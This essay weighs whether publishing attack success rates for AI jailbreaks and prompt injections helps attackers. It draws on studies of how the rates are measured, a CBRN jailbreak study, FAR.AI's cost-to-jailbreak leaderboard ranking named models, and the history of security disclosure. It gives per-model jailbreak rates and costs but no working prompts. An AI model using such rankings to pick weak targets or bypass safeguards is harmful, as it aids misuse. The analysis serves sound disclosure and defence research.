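# Does publishing attack success rates help attackers who already know the technique?

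## What attack success rates measure and what they could add to a known attack

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Against AI models, testers often use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. They also use prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or a web page for an AI agent to read and follow. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked.

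An attack is often already public when researchers measure its success rate. Reporting that it works 60% of the time gives readers no instructions, and those who know the method could in principle find the rate by trying it. Some people therefore consider the rate harmless, while others think it gives attackers confidence or directs them to the weakest system, so researchers should withhold it or make it less precise. The risk depends largely on what information the published rate includes.

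### The parts of the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides the measurement of a jailbreak success rate into four parts. The first is the attacks, which consist of a set of harmful requests and a method of altering them. The second is the target, a model with particular settings, since the same model can behave differently under other standing instructions or with more randomness in its output. The third is a judge, which decides whether each answer counts as a success and may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. The fourth is a rule for combining several tries at the same request into one result.

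Changing any one of these can greatly raise or lower the rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models that anyone can download. One family of attacks scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 final answers the team reviewed from one model, 31 only restated the request.

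Attack success rates also depend on the set of attacks tested. In July 2026 the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 when the attacker had 15 attempts, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a test report released with that model, gives a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5. By then, the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the safeguards running during the test had changed. A percentage therefore means little without its test conditions, and Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that many published rates support the comparisons people draw from them.

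### Why the number of tries matters

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates are shares of goals achieved, although the name suggests a share of attacks. A goal counts as achieved if any of the tries at it worked, so more tries mean a higher rate even if the attack has not improved.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that this effect invalidated. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but they had allowed theirs 392 responses per request and the rival one. With 392 responses, a 1% chance of success on each is enough to reach 98%.

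An attacker may not even need a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave an older small model 50 harmful requests without altering them. Their language-model judge found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when the model answered each 100 times.

Real tries are seldom independent, though, most often because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and half never do. The average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries per request succeed on 43% of requests instead of 63%, and no number of tries will succeed on more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts. On any single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The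 average success rate over all prompts rises much more slowly because a few prompts very rarely succeed. Its negative logarithm follows a power law, roughly a·K^(−b), where K is the number of tries. One small model was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, and its average rose faster.

Published prompt-injection success rates fall short in the same way. The table compares figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from Schneier with the rates that independent tries would give.

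| Model | Rate for one try | Tries | Published rate | Rate if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

For some tests, Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, which shows how unevenly the successes were spread. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Fable 5 was operating a computer. Without an extra layer of injection detection, 2.50% of attempts succeeded. Those successes came from only six scenarios, though nearly all 14 would have had at least one if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

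The independence assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the next try, so the simple formula understates the risk. The formula overstates the risk if defenders notice the failures and block the account, or if the model's output has no randomness and the attacker keeps sending the same prompt.

### How finely to publish

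The least detailed result is a single rate pooled across every system and attack in the test. Testers can also break the rate down by system, type of harm or type of attack. Combining these breakdowns gives the most detailed figure, the rate for one attack on one named system.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, published at all of these levels. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team, from the company Enkrypt AI, wrote 200 requests across the four domains and put each to ten commercial models in three forms: directly, in an obfuscated form meant to get past keyword filters, and inside a jailbreak that other researchers had described in 2023. Two people rated each answer safe or unsafe. (The team also ran 180 requests from an existing benchmark.)

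| Level of detail | Rates that Kumar and colleagues published |
|---|---|
| Everything pooled | 57.1% |
| By model | from 13% to 94% |
| By domain of harm | medians from 55.1% to 71.3% |
| By type of attack | medians of 33.8% (direct), 51.5% (obfuscated) and 86.0% (jailbreak) |
| By type of attack on each named model | from 2% to 96% |

The pooled 57.1% equals the plain average of the three rates by type of attack. That figure alone doesn't show that one method did more than twice as well as another, or that attacks succeeded seven times as often on one model as on the most resistant one. The more detailed rates are less precise. Each rate for one type of attack on one model rests on 200 answers, so a figure near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. All of these rates are for single tries, with the models' randomness switched off.

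Kumar and colleagues told the affected developers before they published, and they withheld the full set of prompts and the obfuscation code. Readers therefore get no ready-made attack, but they do learn how often a jailbreak from the open literature worked in mid-2025, and on which products. People disagree about disclosing this kind of information.

AI developers differ in how much detail they publish about attack success rates. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for four kinds of task, including some rates for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of task, and Google published none. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests looking at the rate for each task as well as the overall rate, and testing repeated attempts because the results may be more realistic.

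### What "already known" can mean

People who defend publication often say that the technique is already known. This could mean that the idea is public, so anyone who reads the field has heard that this kind of attack exists. It could also make the much stronger claim that working instructions are public. Or it could mean that the people likely to misuse the technique have noticed it, which doesn't follow from either the idea or the instructions being public.

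*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides terms for these distinctions. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It is an idea hazard when the general idea is enough to create the risk, a data hazard when the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, and an attention hazard when merely pointing at something already public raises the risk. Bostrom also writes that just demonstrating that a thing is possible sometimes makes it likelier that somebody else will manage it. This applies rather well to success rates, which show that an attack is possible and how often it works.

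The charity incubator Nonlinear compiled notes on this literature, including a summary of an essay claiming that discussing something already public is no information hazard at all. An annotator objects that public knowledge comes in types and degrees, and that a blanket rule would make it too easy to rationalise a disclosure. The notes also include a warning against assuming that what is technically available to anyone is widely known in practice.

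The jailbreak in the CBRN study shows that an attack can be known in one sense and not in another. Its idea had been in print since 2023, but the particular prompts that Kumar and colleagues used stayed private. We can only guess whether anyone who wanted a CBRN weapon had noticed the method.

### Four ways a number could help

The harm to weigh against publishing is marginal uplift, which is the ability or willingness to do harm that an attacker would not have had without the publication. The CBRN figures give nothing to someone who would have tried the strongest public jailbreak on the most permissive model anyway, but the same page might greatly help someone who would have given up after one refused request. Uplift therefore depends as much on the reader as on the number, and also on how soon that reader would have learned the same thing elsewhere.

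An attack success rate can only help someone who already knows the technique by changing what they decide, because it contains no instructions. It could plausibly change four decisions.

1. *Whether to attack at all.* Someone who assumes that the safeguards hold may never start. A high rate could change their mind, and a low one could put off somebody who had meant to try. Even a pooled figure can have this effect, since all it has to shift is attacker confidence, the probability an attacker assigns to their attempt succeeding.

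2. *Which method to use.* This takes rates by type of attack, such as the 33.8% and 86.0% in the CBRN study. Such rankings are fragile, however. Nguyen and colleagues saw one attack lead another by 32 percentage points, then trail it by 50 after they changed how many tries each got and how one of them searched. An attacker working under other conditions than the testers could easily pick the worse method.

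3. *Which target to choose.* Here the attacker needs rates for named systems. The figures that Schneier quotes run from 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT 5.6 Luna, each within 15 attempts. How useful that is depends on the crime. A person after dangerous instructions can take the question to any model capable of answering it. A person hiding instructions in emails has to deal with whatever agent the victim happens to use.

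4. *When to persist and when to stop.* This calls for a rate per try, or better, rates at several numbers of tries. If each try has an independent 1% chance, 30 failures in a row will happen 74% of the time, and an attacker who does not know the rate may well take them for proof that the attack is dead. The opposite mistake is possible too. In eight of the 14 computer-use scenarios, all 200 attempts against Claude Fable 5 failed, and an attacker who knew that might not bother with a 201st. Stopping at the right moment matters because tries are not free: as Anthropic notes, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

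## The case for publishing the numbers

Supporters of publishing argue that a success rate gives attackers very little, because they can try a known technique themselves. They argue that it is much more useful to people who own, buy or depend on the system, who usually cannot test it and would otherwise go on trusting a protection that may not work.

The argument is older than computers. The security researcher Matt Blaze, in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, quotes the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs, who wrote in 1853 that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Hobbs compared people who worried that open talk about insecure locks would teach dishonesty with those who had objected to an exposé of how London milkmen adulterated milk. He wrote that the milkmen already knew how, and that the exposure only taught customers to be careful.

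### Locks and domain names

Blaze had his own reasons for liking the passage. In 2002, at AT&T Labs, he worked out that anyone with the key to one lock in a master-keyed building could make a key that opened all of them. After the *New York Times* covered his paper the following January, angry locksmiths wrote to him. Blaze (2003) recalls in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of them complained both that everybody already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish, and a few added that it couldn't work.

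The two main complaints are compatible if "everybody" means locksmiths and burglars. Schneier writes in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that both groups had known the technique for over a century, while the customers who bought these systems did not know about it. Blaze writes in his essay that the industry had known for over half a century. Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote in a 2003 mailing-list post, *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, that the techniques were more than 100 years old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course. There is less evidence that criminals knew. Blaze cites old internet postings and colleagues who remembered such tricks from college, and nobody seems to have counted burglaries.

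Owners could fix the flaw completely only by giving up master keys. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) also lists less drastic options: buying one of the designs that resist the attack, or dividing a building into several separate systems so that one copied key opened less. Blaze thinks the resistant designs had sold badly because customers didn't know why they might want them. So information can be useful even when nobody can repair the flaw, and the situation with jailbreaks is roughly the same.

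Blaze first circulated the details quietly among lock, police and security specialists, and published when he saw signs that the details were spreading underground. Steven Bellovin waited much longer to publish a way he had found to break into computers by abusing the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of host names. Linux Journal dates his paper to 1990 and its release to 1995. In between, he shared it only with trusted colleagues and CERT, a team that coordinates responses to security flaws. He published it after the attack turned up in real use. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), Bellovin concludes that the delay mostly held up the development of countermeasures, and that he was wrong to wait.

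Bellovin's admission is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he doesn't know how the attack got out. Attackers may have rediscovered it, which would support Hobbs, but a colleague may equally have been careless with the paper, or somebody may have stolen it. Private disclosure also achieved something, since the abstract of *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* (Bellovin, 1995) mentions a defence that Berkeley built in response to his reports.

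Bellovin also argues that silence can give information away. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed the missing papers, took them as a sign that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Similarly, if testers published success rates only when the results were good, readers would soon learn that a missing rate meant a bad result.

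Both men published a method, which gives an attacker far more than a percentage does. If the argument for publishing works for methods, it ought to work more easily for rates. But publishing a rate also has smaller benefits, because it doesn't show anyone how to build a countermeasure. Publishing ready-made code can go badly. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) discusses Blaze's case alongside that of David Litchfield, who had included sample code in a warning about a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Whoever wrote the Slammer worm used that code as a template. Litchfield had second thoughts about releasing such code, but decided to continue.

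### The argument in ethics statements

Researchers who attack AI systems now make Hobbs's argument in the ethics sections of their papers, usually by saying that publication gives attackers little additional help.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, is a good example. In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Li looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An ordinary AI agent with web search linked six of those 24 to particular publications, and in some cases to a single person. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. (Six out of 24 is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%.)

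Li judges that publishing adds limited risk. The tools are widely available and the attack takes no special skill or equipment, so motivated attackers could plausibly discover it and may be using it already. Li weighs this risk against the benefit to other researchers, who can use the publication to recognise the threat, measure it and work on defences. Li told Anthropic within a day of the release, and withheld the identities, the code, the detailed prompts and the steps for bypassing the models' safeguards.

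Li shows that others could find the attack, but not that they had. Li also cites the ease of the attack both as a reason why publication adds little risk and as a reason to keep the prompts private. These positions are consistent if the prompts would save an attacker real effort and the 25% success rate would not. Even so, someone deciding whether to try the attack now knows that it works fairly often and takes very little effort.

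The other half of Hobbs's argument, that the victims can act on the news, is weaker here than it was for locks. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing more. The scientists in the dataset could do nothing equivalent to changing their locks. The news is more likely to help people who have not yet agreed to an interview.

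### What defenders and buyers cannot see

In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) defends publishing attacks against the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox, who had argued that prompt injection has no patch, so publishing successful attacks helps attackers and makes nobody safer. Miessler answers that a defence that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is still well worth having, and that defenders build better ones when they know how real attacks work. He adds that attackers serious about working at scale have long known how to generate and combine attack strings automatically.

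Most of this argument rests on Miessler's experience in the trade. For the historical record, he relied on research by his own AI system, and he describes the findings as mixed but favouring defenders. He also accepts limits on disclosure. The testers he knows will discuss a technique or a category of attack in public, but they keep private the exact strings that worked against a customer. Publishing a success rate for a category of attack is consistent with that practice, though publishing one for a named customer's system would be more awkward.

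Buyers may be looking at the wrong number. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco, which sells security products, put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and also ran 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the longer attacks. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its failure rate on the longer attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. A company choosing between models would struggle to guess either fact, and Conley and Chang describe this as an information gap that may affect regulators, business customers and users.

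They want developers to publish, with every release, a success rate for each of five families of multi-turn attack. Averaged over all 15 models, the rates for the families ranged only from about 20% to 30%. Within each family, though, the most and least exposed models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Buyers need to know the rates for each model, but an attacker with a preferred method would also want them when choosing a target. The best-known ranking of 2026 raises the same problem more sharply.

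### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The leaderboard ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), covers four current flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

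The team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of its own. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500. The team also wrote 360 harmful requests as targets, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks.

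Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A variant first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests and called a variant a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). A "universal" jailbreak can therefore fail on some requests in its domain and may not work in any other domain.

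Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, they wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
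| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, success rates under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated, so the expert mostly did better against the same weak points rather than finding new ones.

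The $58 is an average, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Sixty-three at $58 each implies a total of roughly $3,700. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who works through variants one at a time and stops at the first success. In outline,

cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried before one works × attempts per variant.

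They then raised the estimate where the successful variants were near-copies of each other. If this attacker screens each variant on eight requests and pays for a full test only when the variant looks promising, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. Without the screening, the ranges are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. The cost of breaking a model can vary more than tenfold with assumptions about the attacker, but the order of the models stayed the same in every version the team tried.

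A search that finds nothing may have missed something. If a search would turn up three successes on average, it has about a 5% chance of turning up none, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. The team put that three into its formula and concluded with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it by the same method would cost at least $14,200. The team left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts after each refusal, because they cost more to run. Someone got further by other means, either before or after the team's search. Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

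FAR.AI published the ranking, the counts, the costs and a general description of the kinds of technique used. It redacted operational details of the successful jailbreaks and abridged the two sample transcripts it printed. AI companies saw an unredacted version before the launch so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can apply for the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

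The $58 figure spread the furthest, but without its conditions. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the random search found none for biology. Three days later, the Russian site SecurityLab published Antipov's (2026) *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"). FAR.AI had neither bought such instructions nor tested whether the models' answers were accurate.

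### Does the ranking tell attackers where to go?

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another that will help. Their report also names the model that is cheapest to break and lists results by domain, so a reader planning a particular crime can look up the relevant column. According to FAR.AI's launch post, breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain costs $24.

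The first of three answers in FAR.AI's materials is that the ingredients are already public. According to the launch post, someone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching, and attackers who meet a refusal will probably try several models anyway. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said the team had deliberately kept to fairly basic methods because it was setting a minimum standard, not the hardest possible test.

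This is a good answer to the charge that FAR.AI handed out a capability, but a weaker one to the concern that the figures help attackers choose a target. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word public prompts to do worse, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the prompts they found and built software to combine them. They accept that the dollar figures assume access to that software and aren't a real price for anyone without it, but they say the figures are still a meaningful comparison of how hard the models are to break. An ordinary attacker could therefore still use the ranking to choose a target.

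Without the ranking, an attacker who tried the four models in random order would reach one of the two weak ones by the second choice five times out of six, although testing each model takes some money and effort. The ranking also wasn't entirely new. Two months earlier, Conley and Chang had found the highest multi-turn rates in a Grok model and a Gemini model, at 88.30% and 73.35%. By December 2026, publishing such numbers was routine. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of breaking the safeguards of each of 54 models in one attempt, separately for chemical and biological weapons. It also names the easiest and hardest models to break in Gray Swan's latest red-teaming contest, but keeps its test questions private. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, partly based on attacks, to help customers choose between models.

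Each new ranking therefore tells attackers less than the one before. That helps justify later rankings but not the first, and it would be odd for testers as a group to defend their rankings by citing each other's.

FAR.AI's second answer is that developers can fix the weaknesses. Each is exposed by a known type of attack that other companies' defences already stop. But the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, according to the launch post. If a company that is behind needs close to that long, attackers can use the ranking for many months before it goes out of date. FAR.AI gave the companies advance notice but doesn't mention holding back the results until they had a fix.

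The third answer is that a public score puts pressure on companies. Customers, governments and rivals can hold it against a company that has neglected its safeguards, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts. Gleave says one developer will treat a private report of a serious universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another will say of the same kind of output that it is "not on our roadmap". He says Grok and Gemini resist biological requests so much better than chemical ones partly because developers started with biology and concentrated their voluntary commitments on it. It is also easier to say which biology questions are dangerous. The early focus on biology fits the idea that companies build safeguards where people are watching, but it doesn't show that a leaderboard would have the same effect, and the two months after Cisco's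 report were too short to tell.

The reply succeeds, I think, against the claim that FAR.AI armed anyone.

The case for publishing is weaker for attackers who would have given up after one or two refusals but now have a reason to try a particular product. Nobody knows how many such people there are. In their case, the benefit of publishing depends on how fast the named companies respond, so the timing of publication matters nearly as much as its content.

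### A clearing house for jailbreaks

The proposal from Gleave and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, concerns timing. They do not want people to post powerful jailbreaks openly, since criminals could use them before the developer reacts, but they complain that researchers have few good alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can silence them indefinitely, even about problems the company has fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

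The developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by rules that they don't publish, and they have an interest in low grades. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is an exception in some respects. Anyone can submit there without a secrecy agreement, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

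One proposal is for an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT centre that has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Once the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were, and how long the developer took to fix them.

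This would help attackers less than an immediate ranking, because the developer would have had a chance to close a jailbreak before it entered the statistics. Buyers could also learn from the time to fix how the company behaves once it knows about a jailbreak, which they can't learn from any success rate. An attacker could still use the fix times to choose a target, since a new jailbreak is more useful against a model whose developer usually takes three months to fix one than against a model whose developer takes three days.

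Buyers and attackers would misread the frequency figure unless it appeared alongside some measure of how hard people had tried to break each model. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 variants against each of its four main models, whereas a clearing house would count whatever people chose to send in. A popular model with a generous bounty would attract more people looking for attacks and so more reports, and could easily look worse than a model with weaker safeguards that few people had tested.

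In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT centre's existing process. But developers do not have to respond to the reports they receive.

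## The case for withholding the numbers

People who want testers to withhold success rates can accept most of what Hobbs said about locks, including that rogues may well know the technique already. But an attacker who knows of a hundred techniques still has to decide which is worth trying, and a published success rate can settle that. Governments have sometimes reasoned this way. Wartime censors hid whether enemy weapons were getting through, and US agencies keep the results of covert tests at airport checkpoints secret.

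### One method out of many

Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard explains how publishing success rates could help attackers who already know the techniques. Bostrom writes that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the most promising one. Pointing out a few of the best shortens the search, even if all of them are already in print. Suppose an attacker has collected 200 published methods, of which only one works, and tries them in random order. Finding the one that works takes about 100 tries on average. If a test report narrows the list to five, the average falls to three, even though the attacker already had all five methods.

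Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. A good red team produces something close to a ranked list of attacks, as Kumar and colleagues did with their three types, while a careless one that reports middling rates for everything gives an attacker little useful information.

How much the numbers help an attacker, though, depends on how difficult the search would be without them. Someone who can run 200 jailbreaks overnight with a script saves one night by reading the report. A shortlist helps far more when each attempt is slow or expensive, or could alert the police.

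Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A tester who announces that a success rate is too dangerous to publish may therefore draw more attention to the attack than publishing it would have.

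### Who gains from a finding

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics answered with arguments from software security: attackers could build their own model, defenders needed one to study, and secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version to show that holding it back was futile.

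Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the critics had applied software security's conclusions to AI without checking that they held there. Drawing partly on earlier models by Peter Swire and by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, they set out what to check.

They begin with what they call counterfactual possession, the possibility that the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less a publication adds. They warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A state may well employ people who could reproduce a piece of research, but many other wrongdoers could not.

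Next, the attacker must be able to understand and apply the finding. Some attackers never read research, or wouldn't understand it. Others would understand it but lack the money or additional skills to use it. A publication that contains everything needed for the crime is an extreme case.

Together, these two steps suggest that attackers of middling skill gain most, because beginners can't use the finding and experts could have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". If an attacker could use a published finding with probability u, and would otherwise have obtained and used it with probability d, then publication adds u − d to the chance that they use it. With invented figures, that chance might rise from 0% to 5% for a beginner, from 10% to 70% for a competent amateur, and from 90% to 95% for an expert. The amateur gains 60 percentage points and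 the other two gain five each.

Which attackers benefit depends on what is published. Ready-made code mostly helps people with little skill, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. A deep scientific insight helps people who are already very capable but would not quite have reached it on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask the same questions about defenders, who may also already know the finding or be unable to use it. They also ask how many more people will work on a fix after publication, whether an effective fix exists and, if so, whether somebody can apply it centrally or thousands of people must each change something.

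On these questions, software flaws are good candidates for publication, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Master keys are poor candidates because the repair is costly. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, Blaze's discovery, somebody had to visit each building to make it. Nuclear engineering is the worst candidate, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

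Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to patch. When they wrote, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it. They don't count the other benefits of open science, so publication might still be right overall in those cases.

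Their main examples were systems that gave people a new ability, such as generating convincing text. A jailbreak success rate concerns a weakness in a product, which is closer to a software flaw. The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once, although no known change stops all jailbreaks. Nobody can do the same for a model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a success rate for such a model looks more like publishing Blaze's attack on locks.

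### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask themselves, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They acknowledge that an attacker could also get the knowledge from another researcher's publication, but they don't accept this as a reason to publish, or the related excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

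A researcher estimating the effect of one publication would normally count what others are about to publish. If a rival will print the same figure next month, withholding it delays its release by only a month. But the rival can make the same argument. Suppose five teams find that a public attack works on a particular product, and each expects the other four to publish. Each can truthfully say that its own report will make almost no difference, yet the five reports together make the fact very hard to miss. If researchers can't justify publishing by pointing to what others will publish, organisations that rank AI models by how easily they break have to defend the practice of ranking as a whole.

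In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, applies similar reasoning to citations. He writes that linking to a hazard that is already public may seem nearly harmless, but that each link contributes to a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous details become easy for anyone to find. He therefore describes such hazards in one paragraph without citing anything, and tells readers in the next that the omission was deliberate.

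Asking what would happen if every tester published removes a bad excuse, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. Someone who believes that public rankings force careless companies to improve would be glad if every tester published them. A single tester also can't impose a rule on the others. If four teams publish and the fifth doesn't, attackers lose almost nothing, and the fifth team's readers may miss a warning. The argument for withholding is therefore stronger when made by a conference, a funder or a group of testers that can get its members to follow a common rule.

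### When the evidence is the dangerous part

Esvelt's argument about pandemics comes much closer to a case against publishing success rates than most warnings about dangerous research, which concern methods. He thinks the dangerous product is credible evidence that a particular virus could cause a pandemic. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Esvelt (2024) cites a statement he had given it two years earlier, whose title predicts that such evidence will "trigger the immediate proliferation" of agents as lethal as nuclear devices.

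The argument is that an attacker may have many candidate attacks, most of which would fail, and no safe way to test them. A respected laboratory that identifies one that would work has done the hardest part of the attacker's job. Esvelt told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that scientists have strong incentives to find out whether a proposed form of attack "would actually function", because controversial results get into the top journals. He saw no opposing incentive nearly as strong.

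According to Undark's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 scientists have the skills to build one kind of pandemic virus, if they can get the materials. He accepts that very few of them, perhaps none, would want to. But he often mentions a virologist who in 1987 joined Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that later attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas, and he expects there will eventually be another.

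Esvelt also worries about how evidence spreads. His 2018 paper discusses a laboratory experiment that was physically harmless and did not much surprise specialists, who knew that other teams had done harder things. News coverage then explained the implications to everyone else. He told MIT News that alarmed critics like himself made this worse by talking to journalists about the potential harm. The headline about a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars shows how easily the same can happen to a figure from an AI test.

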